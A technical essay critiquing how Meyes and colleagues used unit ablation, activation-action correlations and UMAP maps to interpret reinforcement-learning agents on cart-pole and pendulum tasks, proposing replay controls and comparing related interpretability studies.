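The observations about the returns are sound, but the rule used to draw the conclusion from them is questionable. It resembles the inference neuropsychologists draw from a double dissociation, where damage to one brain region impairs one ability and spares another, and damage to a second region does the reverse. Even in brains, this pattern is weaker evidence for separate components than it looks. *Systemic neuropsychology* cites a substantial older literature in which double dissociations arise in networks that have no separate components for the two abilities.

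In the pole experiments, "the first layer" refers to three different layers in three separately trained networks. A layer's position is meaningful, unlike that of a block of units within it, because the first layer always receives the observation and the second always produces the action. Training may give first layers similar functions across tasks, but that is part of what the experiment would have to show.

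The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with how the agents work. In cart-pole swing-up, pushing the cart is the only way to swing the pole, so a network can't have separate parts for swinging the pole and controlling the cart in any simple sense. The pendulum agent has no cart to control, yet every action it takes still passes through the 300 units in its second layer.

Differences in task difficulty may be a simpler explanation for the first-layer results. Oller and colleagues generated 10,000 networks with random weights and no hidden layers, and over 3% of them solved a version of cart-pole balance without any training. On the pendulum task, their best random network averaged about −635, far below −140. Cart-pole swing-up is harder still in terms of the experience needed to learn it. In *Online Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems with Large Uncertainty* (2021), a standard learning algorithm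 needed significantly more for this task than for other common control tasks. An easy task leaves more room for error, so one would expect the balancing agent to survive the most damage to its first layer even if no layer specialised in anything.

Layer normalisation may have helped the network tolerate damage to its first layer. Removing a random half of that layer roughly halves the sums that enter the second. If the normalisation acts on those sums, as it does in many implementations, it scales them back up. Damage to the second layer is not corrected in this way because no hidden layer follows it.

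Difficulty can't explain the second-layer results, though, since the easiest task was among the most fragile. A more promising explanation is the steady shift that appeared in the robot arm. Setting units to zero just before the output tends to add a constant push to every action. On a pendulum with a fixed pivot, a small constant push merely moves the balance point a little. On a cart, it can be fatal. Suppose the agent responds only to the pole's tilt, and the extra push leaves the pole leaning by 0.01 radians, about half a degree. To keep the pole from falling further, the cart has to accelerate steadily at about $9.8 \times 0.01 = 0.098$ metres per second squared. After ten seconds it has travelled

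$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.098 \times 10^2 = 4.9 \text{ metres}$$

and is likely to have reached the end of the rail. An agent that also responds to the cart's position could settle off-centre instead, provided the rail is long enough. Nobody has checked whether this is what happened, but if a constant push is to blame, mean ablation should do far less harm to the two cart agents.

Three agents are also weak evidence for any such conclusion. Whenever two tasks prove fragile and one robust, the fragile two will have something in common that can be taken for the layer's role. Each task had only one trained agent, so the pattern might differ after retraining. Meyes and colleagues write that the universality of their results is "strongly limited", and that caution applies more to the claim about layers than to the returns.

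The taxi study avoided one of these problems by measuring two outcomes in the same network: completing two jobs, and picking up a passenger before visiting a petrol station. Gross and Spieker pruned each layer in turn and found no consistent link between the layer pruned and the effect on these outcomes.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) is the classic warning against this style of inference. It simulated an early Atari games console's processor, which engineers understand completely, and disabled the transistors one at a time to check whether Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Disabling some of the rest stopped only one game, so a neuroscientist might wrongly conclude that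 a particular transistor was specific to Donkey Kong.

Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". The transistors perform simple operations, such as adding two binary digits, and one game may need an operation that another doesn't. The labels "swing-up" and "control of the cart" could be misleading in the same way. For example, the first layer might combine the pole's angle and speed into a quantity that must be precise for swinging up but only approximate for balancing. Damage to the layer would then produce the observed pattern, even though the layer's function isn't specific to swinging up.

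Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Neuroethology of a Virtual Rodent*, reply that the supposed failure of neuroscience's methods on artificial systems is "partly a misdirection". They argue that a chip is an unfair test because neuroscientists developed these methods for real brains, often with brain-like architectures in mind. They have a point, since the balancing agent could lose half a layer, which is closer to how brains respond to damage, whereas nearly half of the chip's transistors were individually indispensable. Merel and colleagues also trained one network on all four of their tasks, so they could compare the same layer across tasks.

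The reply doesn't justify inferences from lesions. The Space Invaders network was a neural network, though a tiny one, and removing its units one at a time still gave the wrong ranking of their importance. A more brain-like system also doesn't help if the experimenter compares whole tasks that differ in several ways.

Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would reveal more if the processor could repeat a single operation. A pole agent allows something close to that, because episodes can start with the pole either hanging or already upright. An experimenter could damage the first layer of the cart-pole swing-up agent and test it from both starts. If the layer represents the swing-up, the agent should fail from the hanging start and still balance from the upright one. The same result could occur because swinging up may be harder, so the experimenter would also need to find damage that spoils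 the balancing and spares the swing-up. Repeating the test on several separately trained agents would show whether the division comes from the task or from one training run.

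## Pole and pendulum agents: correlating units with actions

The cart-pole swing-up agent could fail after losing only 20 of its 400 first-layer units. To find out why, Meyes and colleagues correlated each remaining unit's activation with the agent's actions. They found that the correlations changed most in agents that failed, and inferred that an agent needs a certain pattern of correlations to do its task. But an agent that drops its pole passes through different states and takes different actions, which changes the correlations even if every remaining unit works exactly as before. So the altered pattern may well be an effect of the failure.

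### One number per unit, two per episode

For each episode, Meyes and colleagues calculated the layer's correlation pattern, which in the first layer is a row of 400 values with gaps for the ablated units. They interpreted a strong correlation as a unit's "exclusive contribution to a specific control direction", meaning that the unit is active when the agent pushes one way and not the other.

To compare episodes, they reduced each row to its mean and its variance. If $r_i$ is the correlation of unit $i$ and $n$ the number of units that have one, these are

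$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i \qquad\qquad v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (r_i - m)^2$$

Four units with correlations of 0.9, 0.8, −0.8 and −0.9 have a mean of 0 and a variance of about 0.73. Four units at 0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.1 also have a mean of 0, but their variance is 0.01. The mean shows whether the units correlate more with pushes in one direction overall, and the variance shows how much their correlations differ.

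### Two blocks that made the agent fail

Meyes and colleagues expected agents with a high mean and a high variance to have a low return. They first checked this on the cart-pole swing-up agent with 29 ablations, each of 20 first-layer units. Most ablations left the mean and variance close to the baseline, and almost all of the resulting agents also kept a return close to the baseline.

Removing units 100 to 119 fitted the expectation: both the mean and the variance rose well above the baseline, and the agent failed. Removing units 270 to 289 didn't fit. The agent failed again, but this time both values were small. Meyes and colleagues therefore extended the hypothesis to cover weak correlations, which they took to mean that most units no longer contributed clearly to control. (Elsewhere in the paper they describe both ablations as causing a general increase in correlation, which is hard to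 square with the small values for the second.)

The first failure looks odd because the blocks overlap. Units 100 to 109 also belonged to the previous block, and units 110 to 119 to the next one. Removing nearly any of the other blocks did no harm. If that was true of these two neighbours, the agent could lose either half of the failing block, along with ten other units, but not both halves at once. Perhaps each half can compensate for the loss of the other, or perhaps the agent failed by chance in the one episode that counted.

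### One hypothesis, three tasks

Meyes and colleagues then plotted the mean and variance for every ablation, from 5% to 90% of a layer, in all three tasks.

| Task | Patterns that went with high returns | Their interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole swing-up | Low variance | Units should take a general part in control |
| Pendulum swing-up | High mean and high variance | Units should have specific roles |
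| Cart-pole balance | Low mean and low variance | Units should take a general part in control |

The pendulum results are the reverse of what they had expected, and some ablations even raised the mean, the variance and the return above the baseline at the same time. They concluded that swinging up a pendulum needs specialised units, while controlling a cart needs units with a more general role. Cart-pole swing-up requires both skills, and they don't explain why its pattern should match the cart's rather than the pendulum's.

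The hypothesis was first that strong correlations were bad, then that weak ones were bad as well, and finally that strong ones were good for the pendulum. Each change was reasonable, but with only one trained agent per task, there were no new data to test the final version on. A proper test would fix the prediction before training new pendulum agents. For example, it could predict that a damaged agent keeps its return only if the mean and variance stay high.

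Pooling all block sizes could also make the pattern correlate with the return even if the two were unrelated among blocks of the same size. Larger blocks lower the return on average and leave fewer units for calculating the mean and variance, with only 40 left in the first layer after a 90% ablation. For the pendulum, the starting position could create a similar correlation, because an easy start raises the return and changes the states that the agent passes through.

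### Selective units in image classifiers

Meyes and colleagues compare their result with Morcos and colleagues' work on image classifiers, which they summarise as showing that networks that memorise their training data rely more on highly selective units. That summary merges two separate findings.

The first finding concerns memorisation. Morcos and colleagues trained some networks on images with randomly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. These networks lost accuracy faster than normally trained ones as more and more units were removed. The second finding concerns selectivity, which they measured as

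$$\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is a unit's average activation for its favourite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ its average for all the others. A unit that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. They removed units one at a time from normally trained networks and compared each unit's selectivity with the harm done. The rank correlation was 0.095 in a classifier of handwritten digits and −0.428 in a classifier of small photographs, so in the second network the selective units mattered less, if anything. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers. Neither finding says that memorising networks depend on selective units in particular.

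The two studies also had different aims. Morcos and colleagues tested whether selective units matter when removed, while Meyes and colleagues measured how strongly the remaining units correlate with the action after others are removed. Repeating the Morcos test on a pole agent would mean comparing the removed units' baseline correlations with the drop in return. Meyes and colleagues' recordings contain everything needed for this comparison, but their paper does not include it.

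*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) later narrowed the finding about selectivity by showing that an average score can hide severe damage. Removing a unit that responds to beds from a network that recognises places lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy by 23% for youth hostels and 15% for bedrooms. A unit's selectivity was a good guide to the largest loss in any one class, though not to the overall loss. An agent's return is also an aggregate, so removing a unit that matters only for a brief manoeuvre may hardly change it.

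How much selective units matter also depends on their place in the network and the stage of training. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, found that removing selective units from the early and middle parts of a large image classifier did less harm than removing random ones, but removing them from the last part did more. Selective units in the middle of the network also mattered more during the first few passes through the training data than later.

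It is less clear whether a network needs selective units to learn. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) penalised selectivity during training instead of ablating units. One network's accuracy rose by over 2%, and another lost no accuracy when its average selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5. But when Ranadive and colleagues applied the same penalty to a larger network from the start of training, its accuracy fell. A penalty introduced five passes through the data later had little effect on accuracy.

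Recent results are still mixed on whether a unit's response to a feature is a good guide to its effect on the model's output. In *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026), removing 26 units that respond to classical music and jazz from an audio model changed how well it recognised genres, while removing random units had no effect. Singh and Krishna (2026), however, in *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, studied a model that reconstructs radar images and identified 36 units that respond selectively to speckle, the grainy noise in such images. Resetting these units to the values they take on a clean image made the reconstruction slightly worse. Resetting 64 other units, chosen for their estimated influence on the output, recovered about 44% of the lost quality, compared with at most 5% for random sets of 64.

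What a unit responds to can therefore suggest which ability to test after removing the unit, but it can't replace the test. The same is true of the correlation between a unit's activity and an agent's pushes.

### A changed pattern in an unchanged network

The first layer of a feedforward actor receives only the current observation. If the experimenter clamps 20 of its 400 units to zero after layer normalisation, the other 380 still compute the same function of the observation as before.

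If the intact and the damaged agent start from the same position, they receive the same observation at the first time step, and the 380 units output the same numbers in both. The agents differ only in that the damaged one's second layer is missing 20 inputs, which changes its action. The changed action moves the cart differently, which changes the next observation, and the activations of the 380 units begin to differ only at that point. Any change in their correlations therefore comes after the agent has begun to act differently, so it can't be the initial cause of the changed behavior.

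In this situation, the correlation between a unit's activation and the agent's action can change only if the agent visits other states or takes different actions in the same states, and either can happen without any change in the unit.

A very small example shows how large the effect can be. Let the state be a single number $s$, the action equal to $s$, and a unit's activation $\max(0,s)$. If the agent visits the states −1, 0 and 1, the activations are 0, 0 and 1, and the correlation is

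$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2/3}\,\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.87$$

If it visits 0, 1 and 2 instead, the same network produces activations of 0, 1 and 2, which equal the actions, so the correlation is 1.00.

The network could also have a second unit, $\max(0,-s)$, which responds to the other direction. Over the first set of states its correlation is −0.87, so the two units' correlations have a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.75. Over the second set the unit stays at zero, so its correlation is undefined. If the experimenter leaves it out, the mean rises to 1 and the variance falls to 0.

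A falling pole could produce strong correlations in much the same way. Suppose the action is the sum of the pole's tilt and its speed, on suitable scales. While the agent balances, the pole sways, so the tilt follows a sine wave and the speed a cosine wave. A unit that tracks either one then has a correlation of 0.71 with the action. When the pole topples, tilt and speed grow in proportion to each other, and the correlation rises to 1. If equal numbers of units track these quantities in the opposite sense, the variance of the correlations across units doubles from 0.5 to 1.

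Balancing tasks usually end the episode when the pole drops, so the pole is falling for most of a badly failed episode. That would link high variance to low return in cart-pole balance even if no unit had taken on a new role. It is unclear whether this explains the actual plot, and the pendulum would need a different explanation because failing there means more swinging.

### Where the clamp sits

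All of this assumes that the clamp comes after layer normalisation. Meyes and colleagues write that they clamped activations to zero, which suggests this order, but they don't state it explicitly. In their image classifier study from the same year, they silenced units by setting incoming weights and biases to zero. In a network with layer normalisation, that method could act before the normalisation.

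The order of ablation and normalisation matters because normalisation subtracts the layer's average and divides by its standard deviation, which makes every unit's value depend on the others. For example, if four units have inputs of 3, 1, −1 and −3, the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 2.24, so the second unit's normalised value is 0.45. Setting the first input to zero before normalisation changes the average to −0.75 and the standard deviation to 1.48. The second unit's value is then 1.18, even though its input hasn't changed, and the first unit's value is 0.51 instead of zero.

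Removing 20 of 400 units would normally cause a much smaller shift than removing one of four, but the shift would affect the whole layer. The remaining units would then compute slightly different values for the same observation, so part of the change in their correlations could reflect real damage. The experimenter would still have to separate that part from the effect of the agent visiting new states.

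### Replaying the observations

Replaying recorded observations can separate them. The experimenter records the observations from a successful baseline episode and a failed one, then feeds each recording to both the intact and the damaged network. For each pairing of recording and network, the experimenter correlates the network's activations with the actions it outputs.

| Observations from | Network | What the correlations show |
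|---|---|---|
| Baseline episode | Intact | The baseline pattern |
| Baseline episode | Damaged | The effect of the ablation alone |
| Failed episode | Intact | The effect of the new states alone |
| Failed episode | Damaged | The altered pattern from the original experiment |

If the intact network produces much the same altered pattern when given the failed agent's observations, the pattern is a by-product of failure. Replaying the baseline observations would also show whether the clamp comes before or after normalisation. If it comes after, the surviving first-layer activations will match the original recording exactly.

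If they don't match, a further test would show whether the change in the surviving units matters. Singh and Krishna used a similar technique, which they call a hold. They reset their 64 influential units while keeping the 36 speckle-selective ones at their noisy values, and 96.5% of the improvement remained, so it hardly depended on changes in the selective units. With a pole agent, the experimenter could run the intact network alongside the damaged one on the same observations and keep overwriting the surviving units with the intact network's values. If the agent still fails, the missing units alone are the cause.

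Hawes and Nolan (2026) use such a control in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*. Their agents move along a track and earn a reward for stopping in a zone that is unmarked on half of the trials. The networks are recurrent, so they carry an internal state from one step to the next and can keep track of how far they have come. Hawes and Nolan scored each unit in two ways. The first score was the Pearson correlation between the unit's activation and the agent's location. For the second, they fed the network a precomputed run at constant speed, set the unit's output to the rest of the recurrent layer to zero, and measured how far the most likely stopping point moved. Because the inputs were fixed, the ablation couldn't change what the network observed.

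The two scores often did not match. Units with similar activity could have very different effects on behaviour, even among those most strongly correlated with location. Fewer than 2% of the units, chosen by the replay score, were enough to shift the stopping point predictably. Hawes and Nolan also compared their chosen units with random ones. They trained 162 networks of varied design, about half of which learned the task well enough to analyse.

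Repetition would also help the pole study, whose baseline is a single point on each plot. Running the intact agent from many starting positions would give many baseline points, and an ablation's mean and variance would be unusual only if they fell outside the region those points cover. The pendulum's reversed pattern and the apparent roles of the two layers also need checking in several trained agents.

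### How strongly unrelated signals correlate

Even a large correlation between a unit's activation and an action can arise by chance. Pearson's correlation is most reliable when the samples are independent, but consecutive time steps in an episode are very similar, so a thousand steps may contain only as much information as a few dozen independent observations.

Neuroscientists have encountered this problem repeatedly. In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) simulated neurons whose firing rates drifted at random, independently of the task. A standard analysis classified 42% of them as representing the value of an action. Without the drift, the figure was just under 10%, the rate expected by chance from two tests at the 5% level. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes a satirical 2021 study in which Guido Meijer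 found that 70% of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with the price of a cryptocurrency.

The usual remedy is a null distribution, the range of correlations that would arise if the two signals were unrelated. *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* builds one from 1,000 random pairings of neural activity from one session with behaviour from another, then checks whether the true pairs correlate more strongly. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* uses separate null distributions for stimuli, choices and continuous movements.

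With only one episode, an experimenter can test whether two signals are related by shifting one in time relative to the other. *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (2020) compares the correlation at the true alignment with those at every shift from $-N$ to $N$ steps. In the conservative version, the correlation is significant if the true value ranks in the top $\alpha(N+1)$, so with $N=99$ and a 5% significance level it must be among the five highest of 199. The test requires one of the signals to be stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour doesn't change over time. That might be true while an agent balances a pole, but not for an episode that begins with a swing-up.

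*Permute-match tests detect significant correlations between time series despite nonstationarity* (Yuan and Shou, 2025) presents a method for signals whose statistics change over time, when there are few repeated recordings. With three recordings, an ordinary test that swaps signals between recordings can't give a p-value below 1/6, but this method can reach 1/27 when the evidence is strong. A simulated pole can supply hundreds of episodes, so there is no shortage of repeats here.

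A policy network needs a more demanding comparison than these, though. Nearly every active first-layer unit is related to the action because both depend on the observation, so ruling out chance reveals little about what training produced. A better comparison would be a layer with random weights that receives the same observations. If its correlations with the agent's actions have a mean and variance similar to the trained layer's, the pattern reflects the course of the episode rather than anything the agent learned.

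### What a signed, straight-line measure misses

The mean of the correlation pattern depends on which direction counts as positive. Cart-pole physics is the same in a mirror, so every agent has a mirror-image agent that pushes left wherever the first pushes right, earns the same return, and has correlations of the opposite sign. An agent with a mean of 0.3 and its mirror image with a mean of −0.3 control the pole equally well, so there is no obvious reason why a high mean in itself should help or harm. The average squared correlation, $m^2+v$, measures overall strength and is the same for both agents.

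A strong correlation also doesn't show that a unit contributes to the push. Suppose two units both have an activation of $s$, and the action is three times the first minus the second, or $2s$. Both correlate perfectly with the action, but the second reduces its size. Finding a unit's contribution requires looking at its outgoing weights, or removing it and replaying the same observations.

Meyes and colleagues don't say whether they left out constant units, whose correlation is undefined, or counted them as zero. In the two-unit example above, counting the constant unit as zero would give a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, instead of 1 and 0. An ablation that merely keeps the pole on one side could silence many units, and how those units are counted could by itself change the mean and variance.

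A delay between a unit's activation and the action can also hide a relation between them. If the pole sways steadily and the action follows its tilt, a unit that tracks the pole's angular velocity peaks a quarter of a cycle before the action does. The unit's activation then has zero correlation with the action at the same time step, even though it almost perfectly predicts the action a quarter of a cycle later. Calculating the correlation at a range of delays would reveal this.

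Measures based on information theory can also detect the curved relations that Pearson's formula misses, but they don't show which quantity a unit tracks when several change together. *INTENSE* (2026), a method for finding what neurons in living animals respond to, therefore has an extra step for neurons that seem selective for two related variables. Most of the neurons that appeared to respond to speed also responded to running, and the method attributes their selectivity to running. A unit that correlates with a pole agent's pushes may likewise be tracking the pole's speed. To tell the two apart, an experimenter could feed the network made-up observations that vary the speed and adjust the tilt just enough to keep the push the same.

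## Pole and pendulum agents: the path of layer activity through an episode

A correlation pattern reduces a whole episode to one number per unit, so it can't show when a damaged agent goes wrong. Meyes and colleagues also used UMAP to map a whole layer's activity, with one point per time step, and related the path of the points to the stages of the swing-up. The stages are real, but Meyes and colleagues also suggest that the same state can evoke different activity at different times, which can't be right for a network without memory.

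### Maps of Atari-playing networks

Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) had already mapped the activity of game-playing networks in *Graying the black box*. They studied deep Q-networks (DQNs), which estimate the return from each possible action and normally choose the action with the highest estimate. For each of three Atari games, they recorded the activations of the 512 units in the last hidden layer in 120,000 game states. They used PCA to reduce the 512 dimensions to 50, and t-SNE to reduce those to two or three. Then they coloured the points by facts about the game, such as the ball's position, and looked for what the states in each cluster had in common.

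In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel at one side so that the ball gets above the bricks and breaks many of them. Three clusters contained states where the agent was digging this tunnel. Once the agent entered these clusters, it stayed in them until the tunnel was finished, then moved to another set. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the clusters differed in how much oxygen was left and whether the submarine had picked up a diver.

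The colouring makes these maps more informative than a plain scatter of points, because the ball's position and the oxygen level come from the game and not from t-SNE. The colouring also exposed a weakness in the Seaquest agent, whose estimates of the return didn't rise when it had a diver aboard. But two screens with a full oxygen bar also look alike, so a map of the raw pixels might show some of the same clusters, and Zahavy and colleagues don't report one. They describe a Breakout cluster created by a bug that lets the ball pass through an unfinished tunnel. The network's estimates of the return there were as high as for a finished tunnel, which they take as a sign that it had learned how the game works and not just how it looks. This evidence is suggestive, but a ball above an unfinished tunnel is also a distinctive image.

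Interpreting such maps by eye is slow, so Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor (2016), in *Visualizing Dynamics*, automated it. They ran K-means on the two t-SNE coordinates and the network's estimate of the return, modified so that states close together in time tend to share a cluster. They then counted how often the agent moved from each of the 20 clusters to each of the others, and drew the result as a graph on top of the map. Baram, Zahavy and Mannor (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models*, conceded that the original claim to see skills in the maps had no quantitative support, and added criteria for choosing between such graphs. One is the entropy

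$$e = -\sum_i |C_i| \sum_j P_{ij}\log P_{ij}$$

where $|C_i|$ is the number of states in cluster $i$ and $P_{ij}$ the probability that the agent goes from cluster $i$ to cluster $j$. A cluster with one exit adds nothing, while a cluster with two equally likely exits adds 0.69 for each of its states. Low entropy means that the agent moves through the clusters in a predictable order.

Most clusters had only a few exits, which fits the idea that the agent divides a game into separate skills. The method produces some of this pattern, however, because the clustering groups consecutive frames, which look alike, and because Baram and colleagues dropped transitions with a probability below 0.1. In an extended version of their paper, Zahavy and colleagues report that none of 10,000 models built from random clusters beat the chosen one. That is a weak test, because random clusters ignore both time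 and similarity. A comparison with clusters of the raw screens, made by the same method, would be stricter.

A test on new episodes is more convincing. Zahavy and colleagues built a model from 100 episodes and compared the transitions in the best and worst ones. They then followed 60 other episodes and flagged each one as soon as its transitions looked more like those of the worst episodes than those of the best. The unflagged episodes scored higher than the average of all 60, by 36% in Breakout, 20% in Seaquest and 4.7% in Pacman. The clusters therefore carry information about how an episode will go. The scores are higher because bad episodes were left out, not because the agent plays better, although Zahavy and colleagues call the difference a performance gain.

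### The path through a swing-up

Meyes and colleagues used UMAP to map single episodes of cart-pole swing-up. Each map shows the state of one layer at every time step of two episodes, one from a healthy agent and one from a damaged agent. Each episode has 1,000 time steps, so each map has 2,000 points. They used UMAP's default settings after other settings brought no visible improvement.

In the first layer, the points from the healthy episode start on one path while the agent drives the cart sideways to swing the pole up. When the cart reaches the end of the rail, the points jump to another path. On this second path, the agent is stabilising the pole, which has reached the top with too much momentum. Meyes and colleagues attribute the jump to the cart's change of direction.

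The agent then balances the pole with quick pushes left and right, and the points alternate between two paths, one for each direction of the cart. Later the paths merge as the cart and pole come almost to rest. An upright pole is unstable, so a slight tilt soon triggers new pushes, and the paths separate again.

Meyes and colleagues infer that the network can't solve the task by settling into a single state of activity and has to keep switching between two. Evidence from one agent can't establish this, because another agent might hold the pole nearly still with tiny corrections, as this one does for a while when its paths merge.

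The healthy agent was compared with three damaged ones. One damaged agent had kept its full return, and the points showing its layer activity went through the same stages as the healthy agent's.

Another ablated agent earned half the baseline return. It swung the pole up, held it briefly, dropped it and tried again. The points representing its layer activity lay slightly off the intact agent's path from the start, left it completely soon after stabilisation began, and never formed the two balancing paths.

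The last agent, which had lost units in its second layer, also earned half the baseline return. It balanced the pole briefly and then dropped it, and the pole spun at high speed until the episode ended. The points representing the agent's layer activity moved in a circle.

Meyes and colleagues conclude that leaving the healthy path is fatal to performance. But as with the correlation patterns, the change in activity may be an effect of the failure. The circle is the clearest case, because a spinning pole passes through the same angles repeatedly and so its observations form a loop. Any layer whose activity varies continuously with them will normally trace a loop too, even if its weights are random. The activity of walking robots is also cyclic, because their legs repeat the same movements.

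The small offset at the start of the failed swing-up may have a simpler cause. The clamped units output zero in the damaged agent but not in the healthy one, so the two states differ even when both agents receive the same observation. If 20 clamped units normally output 0.5 each, the distance between the states is $\sqrt{20 \times 0.5^2} \approx 2.2$. Leaving these units out of both recordings would remove the offset, but the paper's description suggests the maps included every unit in the layer.

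### A network without memory

Meyes and colleagues were most surprised that very similar states could produce very different activity. While the agent balances the pole, each state resembles the one before, so they expected the activity to converge on a single point. It followed two paths instead, so they suggested that the network may encode something about the order of the states, which would make its response to a state depend on when the state occurs.

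The structure of the actor rules this out. In a feedforward network, a layer's activity is

$$h_t = f(o_t)$$

where $o_t$ is the current observation and $f$ is a function that stays fixed after training. Layer normalisation doesn't change this, because it uses only the layer's values at the current step. If the agent receives exactly the same observation at step 50 and at step 900, all 400 units in the first layer have the same activations both times, and so do all 300 in the second.

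Such a network can get information about time only from the observation. An Atari screen, for example, displays a score that rises during the game, so two screens could show the same ball and bricks but different scores. Zahavy and colleagues found that the score's pixels affected their networks' estimates. In the pole task, the cart's position could have a similar effect if the cart drifts along the rail while the agent balances. In both cases, the network responds to differences in the observation rather than to time itself.

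The two paths more likely come from slightly different states that need different actions. A pole that leans 0.01 radians to the left needs the opposite push from one that leans 0.01 radians to the right. Suppose one ReLU unit has a weight of 200 on the tilt and another has −200. Their activations are (2, 0) when the pole leans right and (0, 2) when it leans left. The two observations differ by only 0.02, but the activations are 2.8 apart. An agent that switches between hard pushes needs a steep response like this somewhere between the observation and the action. Both activations shrink towards zero as the pole approaches the vertical, which also explains why the paths merge.

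Zahavy and colleagues describe the same problem in Atari games, where similar states often require different actions. In Seaquest, a few pixels show whether the submarine has a diver aboard. If it surfaces without one, the player loses a life instead of refilling the oxygen.

The layer as a whole had two distinct states, although single units correlated only weakly with the action. This also surprised Meyes and colleagues, who infer that units contribute as part of a larger group. But weak correlations can add up without any special coordination. Suppose each of 400 units is on average 0.1 more active when the cart moves right than when it moves left, and otherwise varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each unit's correlation with the direction is then only about 0.1, but the layer's average states for the two directions are $0.1 \times \sqrt{400} = 2$ apart, which is four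 times the standard deviation along the line between them. The actor's units don't vary independently, since they all respond to the same few quantities, but the example shows that the two findings are compatible.

### Gaps that the map creates

UMAP may also have exaggerated the distance between the paths. *UMAP* (2018) introduced the method as manifold learning, which means recovering a smooth surface on which the data lie. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, argue that this description is inaccurate because it implies that a small change in the data always causes a small change on the map. They used t-SNE to map 500 points drawn from two overlapping clouds, then calculated where an extra point would appear as they moved it gradually in a straight line between the clouds' centres. Its position on the map jumped. When t-SNE considered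 only a few neighbours of each point, the map also broke into small fragments. Related methods commonly produce similar gaps.

The jump from swing-up to stabilisation and the space between the two balancing paths could both be gaps of this kind. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, a review by de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), includes a close parallel from biology. It maps 20,300 cells from lab-grown brain tissue at ages from 0 to 120 days. The cells develop gradually, and two methods showed a continuous path from young to old, but UMAP and especially t-SNE showed separate clusters.

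Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, prove that a t-SNE map with perfectly separated clusters can come from data with almost no clusters. This can happen because adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the map unchanged. Suppose the squared distance between two points is 1 if they belong to the same group and 9 if they don't. The distances are then 1 and 3, and the silhouette score is $(3-1)/3 \approx 0.67$. If every squared distance grows by 99, the distances become 10 and about 10.4, and the silhouette score falls to 0.04, but t-SNE can draw exactly the same map. Similarly, a constant added to every distance cancels out in UMAP, because UMAP subtracts the distance to a point's nearest neighbour before it weights the links to the others.

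The pole agent is unlikely to be that extreme. The trick requires all points to be almost equally far apart, which is common in noisy, high-dimensional data. The actor's activity depends on only a few observed quantities and usually changes little from one step to the next, so some points will be much closer together than others. Artificial gaps are a more realistic concern.

Meyes and colleagues also fitted a separate map for each damaged agent, and they point out that even the same healthy episode therefore looks slightly different on each map.

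### Checking the paths

De Bodt and colleagues defend embeddings as a way to notice patterns worth testing, but advise against basing firm conclusions or further calculations on a two-dimensional map. The Atari transition models rely on such a calculation, since they are built by clustering t-SNE coordinates, but the test on new episodes shows that the coordinates kept some useful information.

For the pole agent, an experimenter could measure how far the layer's state moves between consecutive time steps in the full 400-dimensional space and compare this with how far the observation moves. The observations need sensible scaling first, or the result will depend on whether the cart's position is in metres or centimetres.

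| Change in the observation | Change in the full activation space | Likely source of a jump on the map |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | UMAP |
| Small | Large | A steep response in the network |
| Large | Large | An abrupt movement of the cart or pole |

The jump to stabilisation may well belong in the last row, because a cart that hits the end of the rail changes speed abruptly. The balancing paths could belong in either of the other two rows. A silhouette score calculated in the full space, before UMAP projection, would measure how well separated the balancing paths are.

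Mapping the observations with UMAP would be just as easy. If the jump, the two balancing paths and the circle all also appear on that map, they may reflect only the motion of the cart and pole, and the layer's map is no evidence that training produced them.

The paths of a trained network can also be compared with those of an untrained one. In *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks*, McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues (2021) used PCA to map the activity of networks that control a simulated robot gripper. Some received raw camera images, and others received a compressed version that a separate network had learned to produce. States with similar rewards lay close together on the map even when the policy network's weights were random, provided the images were compressed; with raw images, this happened only after training. Like a compressed image, a pole agent's observation is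 a short list of informative numbers, so a random first layer would probably produce some of the same paths as the trained one.

To compare the damaged agents with each other, the experimenter could fit one map to the healthy episode and all the damaged ones together. Repeating the fit with several random starts, and with PCA, would show which features depend on the method. To check for the circle, de Bodt and colleagues suggest persistent homology, which can detect loops in the original high-dimensional data.

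### Agents with memory

A recurrent network can respond differently to the same observation at different times, because its activity also depends on its previous state:

$$h_t = f(o_t, h_{t-1})$$

Suppose a single unit follows the rule $h_t = o_t + 0.5\,h_{t-1}$ and starts at zero. After the observations 0, 0 and 1, its activation is 1. After 1, 1 and 1, it is 1.75, although the latest observation is 1 in both cases.

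Liu and Borisyuk (2024), in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, mapped agents of this kind. The agents had to find an invisible goal in a corridor at the top of a simulated maze. They could enter the corridor the long way round or, in some episodes, through a shortcut that a pink wall otherwise blocked. The agents saw the colour and distance of the walls along 12 lines of sight, and their networks had a recurrent layer of 64 units.

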